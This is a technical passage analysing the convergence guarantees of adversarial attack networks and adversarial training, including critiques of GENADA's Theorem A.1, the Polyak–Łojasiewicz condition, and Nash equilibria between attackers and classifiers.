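$$J(\theta_{k+1}) \ge J(\theta_k) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\big\|\tfrac{1}{\beta}\nabla J(\theta_k)\big\|^2 = J(\theta_k) + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2.$$

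Every step with a large gradient therefore raises $J$ by a substantial amount. The total rise cannot exceed $J_{\max} - J_0$, where $J_0$ is the starting value. Adding up $K$ steps gives

$$\min_{k<K} \|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2 \le \frac{2\beta\,(J_{\max} - J_0)}{K}.$$

With $\beta = 100$, an initial shortfall $J_{\max} - J_0$ of 2.3 and 10,000 steps, the right side is 0.046, so the gradient's length is at most about $\sqrt{0.046} \approx 0.21$ at some step. This bound applies to the step with the smallest gradient, which may not be the last.

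A network with several layers is not smooth over all possible weights, because the effect of a weight in one layer is proportional to the weights in the next. But $\beta$ only has to be valid for the weights that training passes through. By the same calculation, $K$ steps move the weights by at most $\sqrt{2K(J_{\max}-J_0)/\beta}$, which is 21.4 here, so smoothness within that distance of the initial weights is enough.

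Most training also uses random batches instead of the exact gradient. If the batch gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ around the true one and the step size is $\gamma \le 1/\beta$, the expected squared gradient, averaged over the steps, is at most

$$\frac{2(J_{\max}-J_0)}{\gamma K} + \beta\gamma\sigma^2.$$

For $\sigma^2 = 1$, the best step size is about 0.002 and the bound becomes 0.43, more than nine times the value without noise.

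Baronov and colleagues train with Adam and AdamW, which rescale each coordinate of the gradient, so neither bound applies directly to their runs. Their runs are also short. The largest of their three datasets has 613 training series, or 10 batches of up to 64, and they train for at most 200 epochs (passes through the data), or about 2,000 steps. After 2,000 steps, the first bound in the example would be 0.23 even with exact gradients.

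### Small gradients and weak attacks

In the parabola example, the loss is $(x+\delta)^2$, the budget is 0.2 and $x$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$. Suppose the attack network computes $0.2\tanh(w_2\tanh(w_1 x))$. If both weights are zero, the gradient is zero because changing either weight alone has no effect. The network then leaves every input unchanged, and the average loss is 0.240 below what the best attack achieves. These weights are a saddle point, and raising both together increases the loss. Training normally starts from random weights, so it is unlikely to get stuck at this point.

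Local maxima are harder to avoid. In the three-class linear classifier on which FGSM and PGD moved the input the wrong way, the loss has a shallow minimum at $t = -0.05$. Suppose an attack network with a budget of 1 trains on the single input $t = 0$ and initially leaves it unchanged. Small gradient steps never lower the loss, so they cannot move the altered input past the minimum. The network learns to push right, although pushing left would raise the loss more.

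This happens however wide the attack network is. Extra units give training more ways to adjust the change to the input, but they don't affect how the classifier's loss depends on that change. With many training inputs, updates made for the others might carry this one across the minimum. Larger or noisier steps might also do so, but the stationarity bound doesn't guarantee that either will.

### What the PL condition adds

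The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant $\mu > 0$ is

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(J_{\max} - J(\theta)\big).$$

The inequality implies that $J(\theta)$ is close to $J_{\max}$ when the gradient is small. At a stationary point the left side is zero, so $J(\theta)$ must equal $J_{\max}$. This rules out saddle points and local maxima below $J_{\max}$.

How much it helps depends on $\mu$. With $\mu = 0.01$ and the squared gradient of 0.046 from above, the shortfall is at most $0.046/(2 \times 0.01) = 2.3$. The shortfall was already 2.3 before training started, so the bound doesn't show that training reduced it.

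If the condition holds at every step, one can do better by applying it each time. Combined with the guaranteed rise per step, it gives

$$J_{\max} - J(\theta_{k+1}) \le \Big(1 - \frac{\mu}{\beta}\Big)\big(J_{\max} - J(\theta_k)\big).$$

In the example, each step removes at least 0.01% of the remaining shortfall. After 10,000 steps the shortfall is at most 0.85, and getting it below 0.01 takes about 54,000 steps. Researchers call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the shortfall falls along a straight line.

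### GENADA's Theorem A.1

Baronov and colleagues combine the PL condition with an approximation argument. Write $h_x(\delta)$ for the loss on input $x$ after the change $\delta$, $\delta^*_x$ for the best change, and $a_\theta(x)$ for the network's change. The theorem has three assumptions:

- **A1.** The loss $h_x$ is smooth in $\delta$ with constant $L$, for every $x$.
- **A2.** For every $\eta > 0$, some weights $\theta^*$ give $\|a_{\theta^*}(x) - \delta^*_x\| \le \eta$ for all $x$.
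- **A3.** Some $\mu > 0$ satisfies $\frac12\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \ge \mu(J(\theta^*) - J(\theta))$ for all $\theta$.

If training stops at weights $\theta_k$ where the gradient of $J$ has length at most $\kappa$, the theorem concludes that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_x(\delta^*_x) - h_x(a_{\theta_k}(x))\big] \le \frac{L}{2}\eta^2 + \frac{\kappa^2}{2\mu}.$$

The left side is the amortization gap. The theorem assumes the gradient is small and doesn't limit the number of steps needed to get there. The stationarity bound could limit that number, but it requires $J$ to be smooth in the weights, whereas A1 concerns smoothness in the change.

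Baronov and colleagues justify A2 with universal approximation theorems. As the parabola example showed, uniform approximation fails where the best attack is discontinuous in the input. It also fails if both labels can occur at the same $x$ and require different changes, since GENADA's network doesn't take the label as input.

The first half of the proof compares $a_{\theta^*}(x)$ with $\delta^*_x$. It starts from the upper bound that smoothness provides:

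$$h_x(a_{\theta^*}(x)) \le h_x(\delta^*_x) + \langle\nabla h_x(\delta^*_x),\, a_{\theta^*}(x) - \delta^*_x\rangle + \frac{L}{2}\eta^2.$$

Because $\delta^*_x$ is the best permitted change, the inner product is at most zero. Baronov and colleagues drop it and conclude that $h_x(\delta^*_x) - h_x(a_{\theta^*}(x)) \le \frac{L}{2}\eta^2$. But dropping it shows only that the network's loss exceeds the best attack's by at most $\frac{L}{2}\eta^2$, which is trivial because no permitted change has a higher loss than the best attack.

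The proof needs a lower bound on the network's loss, which the smoothness inequality for errors at the edge of the budget provides. The inner product then counts against the network, and the theorem becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_x(\delta^*_x) - h_x(a_{\theta_k}(x))\big] \le \eta\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla h_x(\delta^*_x)\| + \frac{L}{2}\eta^2 + \frac{\kappa^2}{2\mu}.$$

For a max-norm budget, the gradient's length here is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. With a slope of 5 at the best change, $\eta = 0.01$ and $L = 10$, the approximation part of the bound is 0.0505, about 100 times the 0.0005 given by the published formula.

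The missing term matters especially for GENADA because its final sign step puts every change at a corner of the budget, where the gradient is usually nonzero.

The bound needs the extra term for a real network, which has a fixed size and a fixed smallest $\eta$. Read literally, A2 requires the same set of weights to contain approximations of every accuracy. In that case, if A3 measured the shortfall from the highest attainable value of $J$, one could let $\eta$ go to zero and the approximation terms would vanish.

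The second half of the proof applies A3 to the small gradient, and its algebra is correct. Baronov and colleagues describe A3 as weaker than concavity because it "allows for multiple local maxima". It does allow functions that are not concave, but every local maximum must be global. *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock, 2026) proves a stronger result for smooth functions on Euclidean space. Translated to maximization, it implies that the maximum exists and that the points where the function attains it form one connected set, so the function cannot have two separate peaks of equal height.

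### Why A3 cannot hold for all weights

Assumption A3 must hold for every $\theta$, which is a much stronger requirement than holding during training. To see what it implies, start at weights that do worse than $\theta^*$ and follow the gradient downhill, so that $\dot\theta = -\nabla J(\theta)$. Let $\Delta(t) = J(\theta^*) - J(\theta(t))$ be the shortfall at time $t$. Under A3,

$$\dot\Delta = \|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta(t) \ge \Delta(0)\,e^{2\mu t}.$$

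If A3 held and some weights did worse than $\theta^*$, the shortfall would have to grow without limit. But cross-entropy is never negative, so the shortfall cannot exceed $J(\theta^*)$. A3 can therefore hold only if no weights do worse than $\theta^*$, so training is unnecessary in that case.

This check of GENADA's assumption is unpublished, but it uses a known method. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Conditions* (2026) also follows the gradient away from the optimum, and proves that when the exponent $\alpha$ is below 2, only constant functions can be smooth and satisfy the condition everywhere. The ordinary condition has exponent 2 and also allows unbounded functions such as a parabola. The theorem by Boumal and colleagues also implies that a bounded smooth objective can satisfy the ordinary condition everywhere only if it is constant. It shows that a smooth function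 satisfying the condition everywhere is a constant plus a sum of squares in suitable coordinates, which is unbounded unless the function is constant.

The PL inequality can fail for GENADA because of its tanh layer. In the made-up two-class classifier, suppose the input is $(0.6, 0.5)$ with label 1, the budget is 0.1, and the attack network has just two weights, which are its raw outputs. If the weights are $(5, -5)$, both signs are wrong and the loss is 0.371, which is 0.427 below the best attack's. Yet the gradient has a length of only about 0.00002, because tanh is almost flat there. The PL inequality at this point requires $\mu \le 5 \times 10^{-10}$, and this bound approaches zero as the raw outputs grow in magnitude. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent would need tens of thousands of steps to correct the signs.

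Saturation slows training on the correct side as well. The best change is a corner, which tanh approaches only as the raw outputs go to infinity, so $J$ has no maximum. Near the corner, the gradient is at most about twice the shortfall. The squared gradient therefore shrinks faster than the shortfall, so the inequality fails for every positive $\mu$.

Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, arranges weaker versions of the condition in a hierarchy. The weakest requires the inequality only where the shortfall is small, and the tanh network violates even that one. Sontag's example of a function that also violates it is $e^{-x}$, which falls toward zero without reaching a minimum. He also gives a cross-entropy example from logistic regression with two data points and one weight. There the global condition fails for a different reason: as the weight grows,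 the loss goes to infinity while its slope stays bounded.

Near the correct corner, the shortfall shrinks roughly as $1/t$ instead of exponentially. This slower rate matters little for GENADA as deployed, because the sign function moves each entry to the edge of the budget as soon as its sign is right.

Limiting A3 to the region that training visits removes the contradiction but leaves the problem of finding $\mu$. At any single non-stationary $\theta_k$ with a positive shortfall, some value of $\mu$ makes the inequality an equality. However, calculating that value requires the shortfall, which the theorem is meant to bound.

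### Training with tanh, attacking with sign

Theorem A.1 bounds the loss of the network that Baronov and colleagues train, which changes an input $x$ by $\varepsilon\tanh(G(x))$. However, they attack with $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(G(x))$. The theorem does not cover this second network, and in general the bound cannot be extended to it.

With the earlier loss $1-(x-0.5)^2$ and a budget of 0.2, the best change to $x = 0.4$ is 0.1, which reaches the peak and gives a loss of 1. A tanh network can output exactly 0.1, but the sign function turns it into 0.2, which moves the input to 0.6. The loss there is 0.99, the same as before the attack. For $x = 0.45$, the sign function lowers the loss from 0.9975 to 0.9775, so the attack helps the classifier.

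The sign step can weaken the attack even when the best change doesn't lie inside the budget. Suppose the network attacking the two-class classifier outputs $(-2, -0.1)$ for the input $(0.6, 0.5)$. The second sign is wrong, but tanh keeps the mistake small, and the loss is 0.678. Sign moves the second coordinate by the full budget in the wrong direction, which lowers the loss to 0.598.

The difference is small if the raw outputs are large. When each is at least 3 in absolute value, switching to sign moves each entry of the perturbation by at most 0.5% of the budget, and a Lipschitz constant for the loss then bounds the effect on the loss. One can check the condition by looking at a trained network's raw outputs.

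GENADA's distilled variant, which imitates stored iterative attacks, keeps tanh when it attacks. Baronov and colleagues kept tanh because the stored attacks contain intermediate values, which a sign function cannot reproduce.

### Wide networks and squared error

Baronov and colleagues justify A3 by saying that overparameterized networks, which have more weights than they need to fit the data, often satisfy the PL condition locally or globally. The proofs of this start from squared error. Let $r$ be the vector of all errors on $n$ training inputs, and let $D$ be the matrix of derivatives of every network output with respect to every weight. The loss is $\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2n}\|r\|_2^2$, its gradient is $\frac1n D^\top r$, and so

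$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{2n}\,r^\top\Big(\frac{DD^\top}{n}\Big)r \ge \lambda\,\mathcal{L},$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $DD^\top/n$. This matrix is the network's tangent kernel. Wherever $\lambda$ is positive and the network can fit the data perfectly, the PL condition holds with $\mu = \lambda$. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) used this connection to argue that sufficiently wide networks satisfy the condition on most of the space of weights.

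$\lambda$ can be positive only if the network has at least as many weights as there are output values in the training set. This minimum is large for an attack network, which outputs a change to every value of each input. GENADA's largest dataset has 613 training series of 235 values each, so the minimum is 144,055 weights. For 60,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, it would be about 47 million.

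Recent theorems establish the condition only near the starting weights. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) gives the reason it holds there: on a ball of fixed size around the start, the outputs of a very wide network are almost linear in the weights, so the tangent kernel hardly changes. Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, treat networks of finite width. If the smallest eigenvalue is $\lambda_0$ at the start, the kernel is Lipschitz in the weights with constant $L_\Theta$, and the region has radius $R$, the PL constant is at least

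$$\mu = \lambda_0 - L_\Theta R,$$

provided that this is positive. They call the global condition too strong to expect for deep networks in general. Their linear rate also assumes that the weights stay in the region. In their experiment on two classes of handwritten digits, a network of width 1,024 left it at a step size of 0.001, when the weights drifted by 1.870. Halving the step size cut the drift to 0.158.

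They measured the PL constant during training by treating the final training loss as the minimum. This is reasonable for squared error on data that the network can fit. For an attack network, it could hide the main failure, which is stopping at an inferior local maximum.

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gives a computer-checked proof that the squared training error of a two-layer tanh network falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 t/2}$, with high probability over the random initialization. Here $\lambda_0$ is now the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. The theorem gives an explicit required width and assumes the biases are not trained. Replacing the usual variance estimate in one step of the proof lowered the width required for that step by a factor of 36 to 121 in numerical tests.

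Similar conditions hold for other architectures. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) proves a local condition for transformers around well-chosen starting weights, and *PC Layer* (2026) derives one for deep linear networks that can fit their data.

Moderate width may not be enough for the PL condition to hold. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies shallow ReLU networks with somewhat more units than they need, and proves that the condition fails even in small neighborhoods of the differentiable global minima. *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization* (2024) criticizes the theory for requiring impractically large networks, and *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) describes it as unsatisfactory because it restricts the starting weights.

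For attack networks there is a more basic obstacle. Replace squared error with the classifier's loss, and let $\delta_i$ be the network's change to the $i$-th training input and $h_i$ the loss there. The same calculation gives

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla J(\theta)\|_2^2 \ge \frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla h_i(\delta_i)\|_2^2.$$

This bounds the shortfall only if each $h_i$ satisfies its own PL condition in the change $\delta$. If they all do, with constant $m$, then $J$ satisfies the condition with constant $\lambda m$. Squared error with its factor of ½ has $m = 1$. In the three-class example, $h$ has a minimum at $t = -0.05$, where its gradient is zero and its value is far below the maximum, so no positive $m$ exists. Width can make $\lambda$ positive but does not affect $m$.

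GENADA's distilled variant comes closer to the theory, since it trains the network to match stored changes in squared error. Three details of its design still interfere:

1. An entry of a stored change equals $\pm\varepsilon$ whenever all steps of the imitated attack push it the same way. A tanh with budget $\varepsilon$ never reaches that value, so a perfect fit is impossible. Training with a larger budget fixes this, and Baronov and colleagues allow it, but they scale the output back when they attack. A network that trains with a budget of 0.5 and learns a change of 0.4 perfectly will then use only 0.32 under a budget of 0.4.
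2. The optional penalty on the size of the change, with weight $\alpha$, shrinks the ideal output by a factor of $1+\alpha$.
3. The tanh layer reduces $\lambda$. Where all raw outputs are near zero, it multiplies the kernel by $\varepsilon^2$, which is 0.16 for a budget of 0.4. Where they are all near 2, it multiplies the kernel by a further 0.005.

Even perfect training would only reproduce the imitated attack on the training set, along with any shortfall of that attack.

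### Proofs for attacks on one input at a time

Attacks that optimize each input separately do not optimize network weights, but their convergence proofs are also local. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) presents MarginAttack, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change that causes an error. It alternates between jumping toward the decision boundary, using a linear approximation of the classifier, and sliding along the boundary toward the original input.

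Their theorem proves that the iterates converge to a particular local optimum $x^*$ under nine assumptions. Among other things, $x^*$ must be the only best point in a neighborhood, the boundary there must not curve too sharply the wrong way, and some iterate must land inside the neighborhood, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Unlike GENADA's A1, the assumptions allow jumps in the gradient, so they can hold for ReLU classifiers.

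In the three-class example, the classifier errs to the right of $t = 1.2$ and to the left of $t = -0.833$. From $t = 0$, the basic version of MarginAttack moves toward the highest-scoring wrong class and stops at 1.2, although the other boundary is closer. Zhang and colleagues recognized this problem and added a scan that tries a move toward each class and keeps the shortest, which would find the closer boundary here. Scanning the classes is practical because there are few of them, but it can't find every local optimum within a class.

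Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, prove convergence for their MinMax attack. The attack searches for a change that causes an error while keeping the altered input as similar as possible to the original, measured by a neural estimate of their mutual information. The algorithm simultaneously adjusts the change and the weight of a penalty for failing to cause an error.

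The theorem bounds the squared length of a vector that is zero when neither adjustment can make further progress to first order. After $T$ steps, the bound is $C/\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $C$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Gradient ascent on a fixed smooth objective needs only twice as many. The limit is a stationary point of the combined problem and may not be the best attack.

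The theorem also relies on an assumption that fails exactly where an attack that makes the smallest possible change ends up. Hsu and colleagues use the penalty $\max(0, f)$, where $f$ is positive as long as the attack hasn't succeeded, and assume that its gradient is Lipschitz continuous. But such an attack ends at $f = 0$, where the gradient jumps to zero. In the made-up two-class classifier, the gradient's length drops there from 3.6 to 0.

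### Good networks that training may not find

Universal approximation shows that weights for a good attack exist, and GENADA's A2 assumes this. Bastounis and colleagues study whether training can find good weights that are known to exist. Their two theorems are about classifiers, and each concerns a different obstacle.

In the first, they construct classification problems for which accurate and stable networks exist, where stable means that tiny changes to the data don't cause errors. They then prove that with enough data, every network of a given size errs at or near some of the data points. The stable networks are larger, so in the terms used for attack networks, this is an approximation error that no training method could remove at the given size. They instead describe it as a failure of deep learning methods to find the stable networks.

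Their second theorem, discussed under universal approximation, shows that for certain training sets, any algorithm for computing the outputs of a loss-minimizing network fails with a probability that can be arbitrarily close to 1/2. Failure means an error of nearly 1/4, where the labels are 0 and 1. For a network with one hidden layer of 10 units, 33 training points are enough for the result to hold.

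The construction uses points along a line, labelled alternately 0 and 1, with every second point raised above the line by a height $\rho$. If $\rho$ is positive, even a small network can compute the label from the height. If $\rho$ is zero, the labels alternate too often for a network of that size to fit them. The algorithm can get the points to any precision but never exactly, so it can't distinguish a very small $\rho$ from zero. Bastounis and colleagues consider this limit realistic because computers round numbers.

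They stress that an algorithm that could escape every local minimum would still fail, so this obstacle is in addition to the ones that the PL condition is meant to remove. However, the training sets are chosen to make the algorithm fail, and the theorem doesn't rule out successful training on ordinary data or show that any particular attack network can't be learned.

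## Convergence when attacker and classifier train together

Attack networks can also help to harden classifiers. In adversarial training, the classifier learns from altered inputs while the attacker adapts to the changing classifier. The goal is to solve the minimax problem

$$\min_f \max_a J(f,a), \qquad J(f,a) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(x+a(x,y)),y\big).$$

The inner maximum is the classifier's worst-case loss, and the best classifier minimizes it. Solving the problem in this nested form takes a lot of computation because every candidate classifier needs its own best attack. Haldar and Song argue that the solution is a Nash equilibrium, so one can train the two networks in turns instead. However, a one-parameter regression model has no such equilibrium if both players must make fixed choices. Training in turns can then cycle, or settle on a poor model while the training loss falls to zero.

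### Training in turns

Haldar and Song's algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Hold the attack network fixed and take $P$ gradient descent steps on the classifier's weights.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and take $H$ gradient ascent steps on the attack network's weights.

The 2023 classification experiments used $P = H = 1$, with learning rates of 0.001 for the classifier and 0.0002 for the attack network.

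A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of fixed choices $(f^*, a^*)$ that neither player can improve on alone:

$$J(f^*,a) \le J(f^*,a^*) \le J(f,a^*) \quad \text{for all } f \text{ and } a.$$

To justify the algorithm, Haldar and Song cite a classical result that the solution of a zero-sum minimax problem is a Nash equilibrium. A zero-sum game is one in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. But the classical theorem, due to von Neumann, is about finite games whose players may randomize. For fixed choices, one can only be sure that

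$$\max_a \min_f J(f,a) \le \min_f \max_a J(f,a).$$

The left side is what the attacker can guarantee by moving first, and the right side is what the attacker gets by moving second. If the two sides differ, there is no pure equilibrium for the algorithm to find.

### A game without a pure equilibrium

Let the model be $f(x) = x - c$, where $c$ is the only adjustable number. The single training example has input 0 and correct answer 0, and the loss is the squared error. The attacker can change the input by any $\delta$ with $|\delta| \le 1$, which makes the loss $(\delta - c)^2$. The attacker maximizes this by moving the input as far from $c$ as possible, which gives a worst-case loss of $(1+|c|)^2$. This is smallest at $c = 0$, where it equals 1.

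The game has no pure equilibrium, even at $c = 0$. The model's best reply to any fixed change $\delta$ is $c = \delta$, which brings the loss to 0. The attacker can then choose a different $\delta$ that raises the loss to at least 1. The attacker therefore gets 0 if it moves first and 1 if it moves second.

If the players take turns to make their best replies, starting from $c = 0.5$, the game goes as follows.

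| Move | $c$ | $\delta$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker replies to the starting model | 0.5 | −1 | 2.25 |
| Model replies | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Attacker replies | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model replies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker replies | 1 | −1 | 4 |

From then on, $c$ alternates between $-1$ and $1$, where the worst-case loss is 4. Starting at the best model, $c = 0$, doesn't help, because the attacker may choose either $-1$ or $1$ and the model then follows.

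Haldar and Song allow both players to be slightly suboptimal, by amounts that shrink as the data grow. There is still no equilibrium here once those amounts sum to less than 1, because for any pair $(c,\delta)$ the attacker's shortfall and the model's excess loss add up to $(1+|c|)^2$, which is at least 1.

More varied data can restore a pure equilibrium. Suppose there are $n$ different inputs, and the correct answer for each is the input itself. The loss at input $i$ is then $(\delta_i - c)^2$. If $n$ is even, the attacker can shift the lower half of the inputs down by 1 and the upper half up by 1. The model's best reply is $c = 0$, and the attacker can't then increase the loss. If $n$ is odd, the inputs can't be split evenly, and the two sides of the minimax inequality differ by $1/n^2$, which is only about 0.0001 for 101 inputs.

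But even when the equilibrium exists, best replies don't converge to it. The attacker's best reply is to push every input down when $c$ is positive and up when $c$ is negative. The model then adjusts to the attack each time, as it did with one input.

### What gradient steps do instead

Real training uses small gradient steps rather than best replies. Suppose the attack network's only weight is its output $\delta$, clipped to the budget. If training starts at $c = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$ with Haldar and Song's learning rates, the model moves toward the attack faster than the attack moves away. Both $c$ and $\delta$ approach $-0.1247$, where the loss and both gradients are zero. Training converges there, but the model's worst-case loss is 1.265, compared with 1 for the best model.

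The attack has stalled at a local minimum of the attacker's objective. A flat training loss is therefore poor evidence that two networks have reached an equilibrium.

Making the attacker learn faster makes the result worse. If the two learning rates are swapped, $\delta$ decreases to $-1$, the edge of the budget, and stays there while $c$ slowly approaches it. The loss again falls to 0, but the worst-case loss approaches 4. In practice, noise could push $c$ past $\delta$, and $\delta$ would then move toward the other edge.

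The nested method, in which the attacker finds the exact best reply before every small step of the model, avoids both failures in this example. At a learning rate of 0.001, $c$ moves toward 0 and then stays within about 0.002 of it. The method works because it finds these exact replies, the computationally heavy part of the minimax problem that training in turns was supposed to remove.

An attack network that receives the classifier's gradient as input can sometimes produce the exact best attack with little compute. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, train such a network together with the classifier. For the regression model, the gradient of the loss at the original input is $-2c$, and its sign gives the best attack for every $c$ except 0, so the same attack weights remain optimal as the model changes. In their experiments, classifiers trained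 against attack networks given the gradient were fairly robust to PGD, whereas one trained against a network given only the image had almost no robustness.

Haldar and Song's convergence theorem applies to the nested problem, and "convergence" there means that the error shrinks as the number of examples grows. The theorem therefore doesn't make up for the missing equilibrium, and it doesn't give a number of steps after which training the attacker and classifier in turns comes close to the best classifier.

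### What randomness restores

Against a fixed classifier, randomness doesn't help the attacker, but against one that can reply, it can. In the regression example with one input, suppose the attacker chooses $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. The model's expected loss is

$$\tfrac12(-1-c)^2 + \tfrac12(1-c)^2 = 1 + c^2,$$

so its best reply is $c = 0$. At $c = 0$, both changes give the highest possible loss, so the attacker has nothing to gain by switching. The pair is a mixed Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which at least one player randomizes, and its value is 1. The model has no need to randomize because the squared error is convex in $c$. Averaging several values of $c$ does at least as well as choosing among them at random.

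Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, prove a general version of this. Their attacker is a generator that receives the input, the label and a random number. It doesn't know the target classifier, only a class of classifiers that contains it, so it looks for altered data on which every classifier in the class does badly. They prove that the order of the minimum and the maximum doesn't matter under these conditions:

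- The loss is convex in the classifier's output, as cross-entropy and squared error are.
- The distance that defines the budget is convex.
- The generator can be any measurable function that respects the budget.
- The class of classifiers is convex, so it also contains the average of any two of its members.

The proof replaces the generator with the distribution of altered data it produces. The expected loss is linear in this distribution and convex in the classifier, and the set of possible distributions is convex and compact. Fan's minimax theorem, an extension of von Neumann's, therefore allows the minimum and maximum to be exchanged.

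The regression model, linear classifiers on fixed features, and the class of all measurable functions meet all four conditions. Neural networks of a fixed size do not, since averaging the outputs of two networks generally takes a network with more units. Bose and colleagues argue that networks are still good candidates because they can approximate any function and form a set that is "almost convex", but their theorem doesn't cover networks.

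The equilibrium gives the attacker a guarantee against unknown targets. The even mix of $-1$ and 1 causes an expected loss of at least 1 whatever $c$ is. Against a known model with $c = 0.5$, the mix causes an expected loss of only 1.25, while the best attack causes 2.25. An equilibrium attack can therefore have a large amortization gap against a particular classifier.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to randomize. For linear two-class logistic regression with a max-norm budget, Bose and colleagues find the equilibrium explicitly. With labels $y = \pm1$ and score $w \cdot x$, the best weights $w^*$ minimize

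$$\mathbb{E}\ln\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If no entry of $w^*$ is zero, the best attack adds $-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*)$ to the input, and the pair is a pure equilibrium.

A zero entry in $w^*$ is harmless if the formula is changed so that the attacker shifts that coordinate by $-y\varepsilon s$, for a suitable $s$ between $-1$ and 1. For example, take an input 0.5 with label 1 and an input $-0.5$ with label $-1$, and let the budget be 1. The best weight is zero, so the original formula would leave both inputs unchanged, and the classifier could then do better with a positive weight. If the attacker instead moves both inputs to 0, no weight does better than zero. A more serious restriction is that $w^*$ has to exist. With a budget of 0.1 in this example, the loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so there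 is no best weight.

### When the classifier must randomize too

The zero-one loss isn't convex, so a classifier may need randomness as well. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, by Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, gives an example with inputs on a line. Half of the data have label $-1$ and lie at 0. The other half have label 1 and are split equally between $-1$ and 1. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. The classifier chooses between $f_1(x) = -x - \tfrac12$ and $f_2(x) = x - \tfrac12$, and predicts label 1 when the chosen function is positive.

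The attacker can move all inputs with label 1 to position 0, where both classifiers misclassify them. It then only has to choose where to move the inputs with label $-1$. The error rates are as follows.

| Classifier | Attacker moves label −1 to position 1 | Attacker moves label −1 to position −1 |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $f_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |

A player who commits to a fixed choice gives the other an advantage. If both choose by coin toss, the error rate is 3/4 and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

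This need for randomness comes from the short list of classifiers. A third linear classifier, $x - 3$, predicts label $-1$ at every position the attacker can reach, so its error rate is 1/2 under every attack. No classifier can guarantee a lower error rate, because the attacker can move all the data to 0 and make the labels indistinguishable. Once the list includes $x - 3$, the game has a pure equilibrium, and the coin toss is worse than always choosing $x - 3$.

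Meunier and colleagues prove that when the attacker and the classifier both use mixtures, it makes no difference who moves first. They assume that the loss is bounded, measurable and upper semicontinuous in the input, but not that the loss or the class of classifiers is convex. It follows that an approximate mixed equilibrium exists for any positive tolerance. An exact one exists if the set of classifier weights is compact and the loss is also lower semicontinuous in the weights, so that it cannot suddenly drop when the weights move slightly.

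Cross-entropy satisfies this condition for ordinary networks. The zero-one loss can violate it if a score of exactly zero counts as an error, because a tiny change in the weights may then remove the error. So for neural networks under the zero-one loss, the theorem guarantees approximate equilibria but not always exact ones.

Knowing that an equilibrium exists doesn't provide a way to compute it. Meunier and colleagues offer an algorithm for a finite list of $L$ classifiers that are already trained. In each round, an attacker finds a nearly best reply to the current mixture, and the algorithm shifts probability toward the classifiers that do better against it. If the loss never exceeds $M$ and the attacker's reply is accurate to within $\rho$, then after $T$ rounds the best mixture so far has a worst-case loss within

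$$2\rho + \frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}$$

of the optimum on the training data. With four classifiers, $M = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 0.04. The term $2\rho$ is the difficulty, because finding the best reply is usually NP-hard. An attack network could supply the replies, but the theorem would then need a bound on how accurate they are.

They also propose a version that doesn't need best replies. It replaces the maximum over permitted changes with a smooth average over random ones that gives more weight to changes with high loss. A parameter $\alpha$ controls the smoothing, and the bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\alpha}$. For $M = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000, and offsetting it would take roughly $22{,}000^2$ extra samples per input. A larger $\alpha$ needs fewer samples but approximates the maximum less closely.

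Another option is to list a finite number of attacks as well as classifiers. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) does this with existing attacks and defenses, then uses linear programming to find the equilibrium of the resulting payoff table in polynomial time. The equilibrium value depends on which attacks and classifiers are listed. In the regression example, a table with only $c = \pm1$ and $\delta = \pm1$ has equilibrium value 2. Adding $c = 0$ lowers the value to 1, which is correct for the full game.

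### Circling an equilibrium that exists

Training can fail to converge even when there is a pure equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with

$$\min_x \max_y xy,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are now single numbers that stand for the two players' weights. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. Gradient descent on $x$ and ascent on $y$ move the pair in the direction $(-y, x)$, which is always at right angles to the line from the origin. The pair therefore goes around the equilibrium without getting closer.

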